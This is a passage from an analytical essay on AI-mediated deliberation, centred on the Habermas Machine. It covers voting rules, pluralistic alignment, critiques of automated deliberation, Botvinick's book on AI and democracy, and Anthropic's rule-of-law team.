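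Their alternative is the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. A coalition with 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it, and larger coalitions need to agree on fewer alternatives. In the insult example, any group with more than 1% of the voters could block the insult. The rule also deals with the missing candidate. Seven of the nine annotators prefer B to C, and with 78% of the vote they can block C if they all prefer a little more than 22% of the possible statements to it. B makes up a third of the possible statements, so C is blocked whether or not B is on the ballot, as long as the calculation still counts B as possible. Somebody still has to define which statements are possible, so the question of who sets the agenda remains. Chooi and colleagues suggest using the output of a suitably neutral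 language model or statements written from the viewpoints of randomly chosen voters.

Chooi and colleagues tested voting rules on 100 simulated voters, each a language model playing a fictional American, and 100 statements, of which each rule saw a sample. They measured how far a winning statement fell short of the veto core, as the share of voters they would have to disregard in every coalition to stop anyone blocking it. On abortion, the topic where Schulze did worst, the averages were:

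| Rule | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| Rule designed for the veto core | 0.08% |
| Borda | 0.75% |
| Schulze | 1.1% |
| Most first places | 8.7% |

Schulze's shortfall was more than ten times that of the purpose-built rule, but it was still small, at about one voter in a hundred. On this evidence the objection is right in principle but has modest practical effects, at least among simulated voters. Drafting made a much larger difference. When all the voters were conservatives, a GPT model read a sample of their proposals and wrote statements on abortion with an average shortfall of 23%, worse than the 18% for a statement picked at random. The purpose-built rule, which chose among the voters' own statements, had a shortfall of 0.13%.

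Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, had already argued that voting on finished drafts lets a language model control the agenda. Their method applies fairness during the writing, building a statement a word or part of a word at a time and keeping the partial versions that best suit the least satisfied person. To score a statement, they had a language model read each participant's opinion and calculate how unlikely the statement was, then took the worst score in the group. On this measure, where lower is better, their method averaged 2.9, a version of the Habermas Machine built by prompting averaged 9.7, and the original averaged 15.7. These results are weaker evidence than they look because the method searches for statements that do well on the same measure, the test covered three questions, and no participants rated the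 statements. Blair and Larson also suggest that the original may have scored badly because a different model wrote its statements.

*Habermolt* (2026) describes a simpler remedy. It keeps the Schulze count but gives each participant an AI agent that can read all the opinions and add a candidate statement if an important position is missing. In the example above, an agent for one of the three people who rank B first could put B back on the ballot. This breaks the monopoly on drafting if the agents detect missing positions and do not all come from the same model with the same blind spots.

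### One statement and many views

Researchers who work on pluralistic alignment have a different worry, that AI systems will reduce people's differing values to one average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines several ways a model can avoid this, but a statement of common ground fits none of them well.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.) A single text can qualify if it brings all those answers together, and Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement may describe disagreement as well as agreement. But the machine selects a statement by members' rankings, so one that four of five members rank first wins even if it leaves out the fifth member's view. Electing several statements would come closer to Overton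 pluralism, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest combining such a set into one response that lists typical answers.

A steerable model can faithfully adopt a given perspective on request. The Habermas Machine does not do this, but its reward model predicts what a person with a given opinion would like, and could help build a model that does.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would. If 29% of people oppose a policy, 29% of the model's answers oppose it. The Habermas Machine's first statements instead gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, so that a single statement took a position 29% of the way from the majority's to the minority's, which may be a position nobody holds. Sorensen and colleagues also describe "jury-pluralistic" tests, which explicitly model the ratings of different individuals. The simulated election resembles these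 tests more than it resembles any of their pluralistic models.

Work in 2026 has concentrated on measuring and training for a range of views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one small model trained to present several perspectives. An earlier system needed a set of specialised models and another to merge their answers. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two benchmarks. OvertonBench uses human judgments to measure how many viewpoints a model represents, and PluralEval compares a model's answers with real crowd discussions. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 wrote book reviews as different personas and touched on 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised, but every model tested covered considerably fewer of the reviewers' overall perspectives.

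*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can look more pluralistic just by producing more views, including some that nobody holds. A test of pluralism therefore needs a reference list of views that people do hold, and whoever compiles and judges that list helps decide what counts as pluralistic. The drafting model in the Habermas Machine has much the same power.

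### Agreement on a text and alignment of a model

Both debates concern how AI systems should treat disagreement, but the Habermas Machine's results show only that a few people can endorse a text about one question after they have all given their opinions on it. A general-purpose model answers millions of people on subjects that no group has discussed, and increasingly it also acts for them. Its users cannot send each answer back to a group for criticism. A model could write excellent statements of common ground on immigration and still give one-sided advice to a single user who asks about it.

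Judging a model by its outputs can also miss the values behind them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well models followed the decision policies of different organisations. In one domain, models reached the right decision about equally often, even though they differed greatly in how closely their reasoning followed the policy. By the same logic, five people's approval of a paragraph is weak evidence of how the model that wrote it would behave elsewhere.

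Conitzer and colleagues sketch a way to connect the two. Developers could run simulated elections on a very large number of prompts, predicting how a representative population would vote, and train a general model on the winning responses. The reward model would have to predict people's preferences on subjects they had written nothing about, and any bias in the candidate responses would pass into the trained model. Tessler and colleagues' experiments did not test this.

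## 2025 and 2026: AI should support democracy, and may endanger it

In 2025, Botvinick and several colleagues turned from how well the Habermas Machine performs to what it could do for democracy. Their follow-up paper opens with a dispute over donor kidneys. In the early 2000s, many people in the United States doubted that the formula for allocating kidneys was fair. It was based on time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a patient could expect, which seemed to disadvantage older people. Patients, doctors and advocates debated it in public consultations and arrived at a new formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. The process took 20 years, and Botvinick and his colleagues ask whether AI could make consultation of that quality quick enough for ordinary use.

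### Fishkin's trilemma

They frame the question with a trilemma from the political scientist James Fishkin. A democracy wants political equality (everyone's voice counts the same), wide participation and careful deliberation, and Fishkin argued that these goals often trade off against one another. Familiar institutions each manage two of them:

| | Equality | Participation | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
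| Mass voting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Online forum | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Deliberative poll | Yes | No | Yes |

A deliberative poll gives a representative sample of people balanced information and a moderated discussion, then asks for their opinions again. It works, but it is expensive, and only participants learn from it.

Arrow's theorem is a result in logic, so no machine can give a voting rule all of Arrow's properties. But the trade-offs in Fishkin's trilemma come largely from shortages of time, money and attention, which a machine might ease. For example, a human mediator can work with five opinions but not with a thousand. Botvinick and his co-authors see the main opportunity in easing such limits.

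### A thousand residents in three stages

Language models can now read a thousand opinions, because the amount of text that the best ones could take in at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2024. Checking a statement drawn from those opinions is harder, because no resident could easily tell whether it reflected them or included some that nobody had expressed. Botvinick and his co-authors also fear that a statement written to please so many people would be short and bland.

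They therefore propose working in stages, from tables of ten people to clusters of ten tables. The idea comes from AI safety research. When a system's whole output is too much for anyone to judge, one way to supervise it is to split the task into pieces that a person can check. Researchers had earlier used this approach to summarise entire books with a version of GPT-3 that could read only about 1,500 words at a time.

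The machine would write 100 table statements, ten cluster statements and one final statement, each based on ten shorter texts. A resident who wanted to trace their own opinion through to the final statement would read 31 texts instead of 1,001: the ten opinions from their table, the ten table statements from their cluster, the ten cluster statements and the final one.

Whether a dissenting view survives depends on the seating plan, though. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents share an unusual view. If one of them sits at each table, each is outnumbered nine to one, and the view may not appear in any of the 111 statements. If all 100 sit in the same cluster, they control its ten table statements and its cluster statement, so their view reaches the last stage as one of ten texts. Whoever assigns the seats therefore has power similar to that of whoever draws electoral districts. Random seating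 would prevent manipulation but would also tend to spread the minority thinly.

Staging could worsen a problem that the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) raise in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. A single language model can repeat the same bias in every summary. Human summarisers are biased too, but their biases differ and tend to cancel out over many summaries. Lazar and Manuali also cite evidence that models capture common points well but miss rare, important ones. In the staged assembly, one model would have 111 chances to make that mistake, and from the second stage on it would be working from its own earlier summaries.

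The proposal also leaves open who would write critiques and rank drafts on behalf of a table. Botvinick and his co-authors have not tested the proposal and call for tests in real settings.

### Proposals that people may reject

The follow-up paper presents the machine's statements as proposals, which people can criticise, revise, approve or reject. Botvinick and his co-authors do not want the machine to make binding policy on its own. They use "common ground" to mean things that people can accept for the purpose of a discussion, even if they do not hold them as deep beliefs. A statement might record only that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give the next meeting an agenda.

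They think some of the most practical uses are local, in school boards, neighbourhood associations and universities. They also suggest that political parties or governments could use the machine to negotiate the wording of a law or treaty, if everyone involved agreed first, but they call this speculative.

The Democratic AI paper of 2022 had already left the final decision to elected representatives, so the limit is not new. It addresses the objection that an AI system would govern, but it protects people less than it seems to. Every round of the 2024 experiments ended with a winning statement, and members could not vote to reject them all. An official may also find a text labelled "common ground of 1,000 residents" hard to ignore, or very convenient to quote. The Brexit referendum was also advisory in law, but the government treated its result as binding.

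### Why the losing side should accept the result

Lazar and Manuali test AI tools against six things that democracy is supposed to provide. One is conciliation, which includes giving the losers a reason to accept defeat. The losers of a majority vote can follow the process and see that they lost. If a language model writes the consensus statement, they cannot inspect how the model produced it or rule out tampering, and the incentive to tamper would grow with the stakes.

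This objection only partly fits the Habermas Machine. Lazar and Manuali write that such systems apply no explicit aggregation algorithm, but the Habermas Machine counts rankings by a published rule, and the members themselves vote on the finalists. Anyone with the rankings could repeat both counts, but the drafting and the predictions remain opaque. Botvinick and his co-authors reply with design proposals, such as letting members correct the predicted rankings, but they have no data on whether people who dislike a statement accept it more readily under these conditions.

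Lazar and Manuali also doubt that politics is short of compromise texts. Whether a compromise attracts support depends on competing interests and strategy, which the experiments leave out, and volunteers in a friendly study may approve a statement because it is too vague to offend anyone. Botvinick and his co-authors list as an open question whether people would deliberate in good faith if the political stakes were real.

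The two sides disagree mainly about citizens' assemblies and other bodies with an official role. Lazar and Manuali want to keep language models out of formal democratic decisions, but they think the models could help in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise and hold leaders to account. The follow-up paper calls online public discussion a "very clear application" of AI mediation. In 2024 Botvinick also co-wrote *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, which Lazar and Manuali recommend as an overview of such projects.

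### Agreement as the goal

A longer critique from 2025, Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation*, examines the idea of democracy behind the Habermas Machine. It argues that the designers misread Habermas, who thought that people who deliberate must be open to agreement but described consensus itself as "unattainable". A discussion can succeed by showing people exactly where they differ, but the machine has to produce a text that the group endorses, so lasting disagreement counts as failure.

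The reply that a group statement can describe disagreement is fair. It weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because people may vote for a pleasant paragraph about shared values over a clear account of a deadlock.

Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine takes people's preferences as fixed and merely maximises them. But mediation left the groups in the 2024 experiments less divided, so the process does change people's minds, although the experiments do not show whether good reasons changed them. He also calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian. That description fits the 2022 system, which added up ratings, much better than the 2024 one.

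Palomo Hernández's complaint about the agenda is easier to address. A language model generated the questions from examples the researchers had written, and the researchers removed any that seemed likely to provoke extreme or offensive answers. The examples ranged from horoscopes to corporation tax, and he says the researchers could have included the regulation of large technology companies. He concedes that choosing questions is not strictly part of the machine, and that participants could choose their own.

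His point about organisations is stronger. Parties, unions and associations connect a small meeting to the wider public, and they can keep pressing for a decision after the meeting ends. The Habermas Machine works with individuals and gives such groups no role. The suggestion that parties could use it to negotiate a text partly answers him, but nobody has tried this.

Palomo Hernández suspects that Google also benefits from the project as marketing, because people who see AI healing political divisions may demand less regulation. Lazar and Manuali mention the similar charge of "democracy-washing" but set it aside to judge the research on its merits. That seems right for the experiments, since the validity of their results depends on their methods, but a company's motive matters more when it chooses which democratic problems to study.

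### People who never meet

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who had criticised Democratic AI in 2022, argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that participants who interact only with a machine are not deliberating. He says people come to understand each other's values through friction and emotional reactions, which the machine removes. The 2024 experiments measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to trust or respect the people they disagreed with.

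Botvinick and his co-authors accept that something may be lost when people don't meet in person. In reply, they mainly argue that people who never meet may write more honestly, because nobody in the group can judge them for it. They add that a face-to-face meeting excludes almost everyone its decisions will affect, so the loss of personal contact has to be weighed against the larger number of people who can take part. They consider it an empirical question whether trust and empathy are necessary for a good proposal, or for people to go on accepting it afterwards.

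The paper cites surveys taken after the 2024 sessions, in which participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. This is encouraging, but people can learn what their opponents think without coming to trust them. The paper also cites tests on Stanford's deliberative polling platform, where participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. This suggests that software can replace a human moderator, but because the participants still talked to each other by video, it isn't evidence that software can replace the conversation itself.

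Sætra also worries that people who regard a machine as neutral will examine its statements less critically. The follow-up paper raises the opposite concern, that people will distrust a good result because an algorithm produced it. The evidence so far fits Sætra's concern better, since participants in 2024 found the machine's statements more impartial than those of the human mediators. That impression could be accurate, and no experiment has tested whether it makes people less careful.

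People using the Habermas Machine still write, criticise and vote themselves. One advocate of public assemblies on AI has compared automated deliberation to sending robots to the gym to lift weights for us, which would not make us stronger. The comparison would fit if the machine built a digital twin of each person and let the twins deliberate, but it does not. It better fits another line of research, in which several of Botvinick's co-authors, though not Botvinick, trained language models to stand in for individuals in a group decision. Lazar and Manuali object to such stand-ins on similar grounds, arguing that nobody develops civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI agent.

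Even so, members of a Habermas Machine group get only limited practice in debate, since they never have to answer an opponent or defend a reason under questioning. Botvinick and his co-authors suggest that AI could coach people to express their views before the group begins, which might help those who write less fluently. They have not measured whether anyone becomes a better citizen this way.

### *AI and Political Freedom*

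In the work on deliberation, the danger is a badly designed system. Botvinick's book, which he wrote alone, is about what AI may do to democracies regardless of its designers' intentions. According to the publisher's description, he expects AI to harm democratic institutions where they are weakest and to give leaders with authoritarian ambitions a useful tool. He observes that public concern about democratic decline arose just as attention turned to AI safety, but that people seldom connected the two.

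The description lists three connections. Mass unemployment caused by new technology makes people more receptive to authoritarian appeals. Security crises could let governments abuse emergency powers. Using AI in intelligence work risks politicised surveillance, in which a government watches people because of their politics.

Unemployment changes what voters will support, an emergency changes what a government can lawfully do, and surveillance changes what it can find out about its opponents. These dangers could reinforce each other. For example, a leader elected by angry unemployed voters could declare an emergency and use surveillance to stay in power. This sequence is an inference, since the description lists the dangers separately.

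The three arguments also need different amounts of proof. The argument about unemployment depends on AI destroying jobs on a huge scale, and on the people who lose them turning to authoritarians instead of an ordinary opposition party. Governments have abused emergency powers without AI, so the argument about those powers depends on AI making crises more frequent or the abuse easier. The argument about surveillance requires the fewest assumptions. Watching a whole population once took an enormous staff, some of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist, and software could do much of their work. The publisher's description does not give Botvinick's evidence for any of these links, and Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today* (2026) repeats the description almost word for word, so it adds no independent assessment.

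As remedies, Botvinick proposes reinforcing democratic institutions and, ultimately, reimagining how democracy works, with "richer and more engaging forms of citizen participation". The description names no specific laws or reforms. A bookseller's keywords for his book include "Deliberative" and "Participation", as well as "Emergency powers" and "Palantir", a company that sells data-analysis software to governments. The keywords suggest that deliberation still has a place in his thinking, though they don't show what the book argues.

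The warning about surveillance also applies to his earlier work. The Habermas Machine collects people's private opinions on divisive political questions and predicts what else they would support. A government that wanted to identify its opponents would find such records very useful. The follow-up paper raises but does not answer the questions of how to protect participants' privacy and who should run the system. If the book is right about surveillance, any government that wants to use AI mediation should have to answer them first.

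### The rule-of-law team at Anthropic

When Anthropic announced that Botvinick would lead its work on AI and the rule of law, it described the work only briefly, as an effort to understand how powerful AI will interact with the legal system. Anthropic's job advertisement *Member of Staff, AI & Rule of Law* adds that the team studies how AI will affect courts, legislatures, elections and oversight bodies, and looks for technical and political ways to protect democratic freedoms. The advertisement has no named author, so these are the company's stated aims and not necessarily Botvinick's own words.

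It gives four areas of work, which it expects to change:

- tests of whether advanced AI systems behave consistently with constitutional norms, due process and the rule of law
- analysis of where AI puts new pressure on democratic institutions, and what could relieve it
- unsettled legal questions, such as who is liable for what an AI system does
- ways in which AI could strengthen civic participation, legislatures and courts

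The first of these suggests a different answer to whose values an AI system should follow. Testing a model against constitutional law lets a developer use the results of procedures a country already has, instead of inventing a voting procedure to combine people's poll answers. Constitutional rights also protect minorities regardless of what the majority prefers, a protection the 2022 experiments lacked. But laws differ between countries, and a leader with authoritarian ambitions may change them. A model that obeyed every valid order could then help dismantle the democracy whose laws it was supposed to respect. The reference to constitutional norms and due process suggests that the team wants a higher standard than obedience to current law, though somebody still has to decide what those norms require.

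The team's published output is hard to find. Anthropic's main research page, *Research*, listed seven teams at the start of December 2026, and the rule-of-law team was not one of them. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress under five headings, and one chapter covers whether AI strengthens democracy and global stability. That chapter is the company's assessment of itself, so it does not replace research that outsiders can check.

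Anthropic argues that its researchers can see information that only AI developers have, which is an advantage in studying the technology's effects. But the team also depends for its data and salaries on a company whose own power is part of the subject. The publisher's description of the book lists the growing political power of technology companies among the public's worries. A finding that Anthropic itself had too much influence over government would be a good test of the team's independence.

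### From combining preferences to protecting institutions

Botvinick's emphasis has changed. From 2022 to 2024, he and his colleagues asked how to combine people's views fairly, and assumed that whoever received the result would respect it. The book is about governments that may not respect it. Only the last of the team's four areas, strengthening participation and institutions, clearly continues the earlier experiments.

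The two concerns were linked from early on, however. In the 2020 interview, Botvinick discussed both losing control of AI and how to choose democratically what it should do. The Democratic AI paper suggested protecting minorities as the law does. The follow-up paper warned that an AI system coaching people one to one could manipulate them. The book's long-term remedy is more participation, which the Habermas Machine was meant to make possible.

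His move to Anthropic probably did not cause the change. Princeton published the book less than seven months after the company announced his appointment, so he had very likely written much of it before he arrived. He had also already held a fellowship at Yale Law School while he worked for Google.
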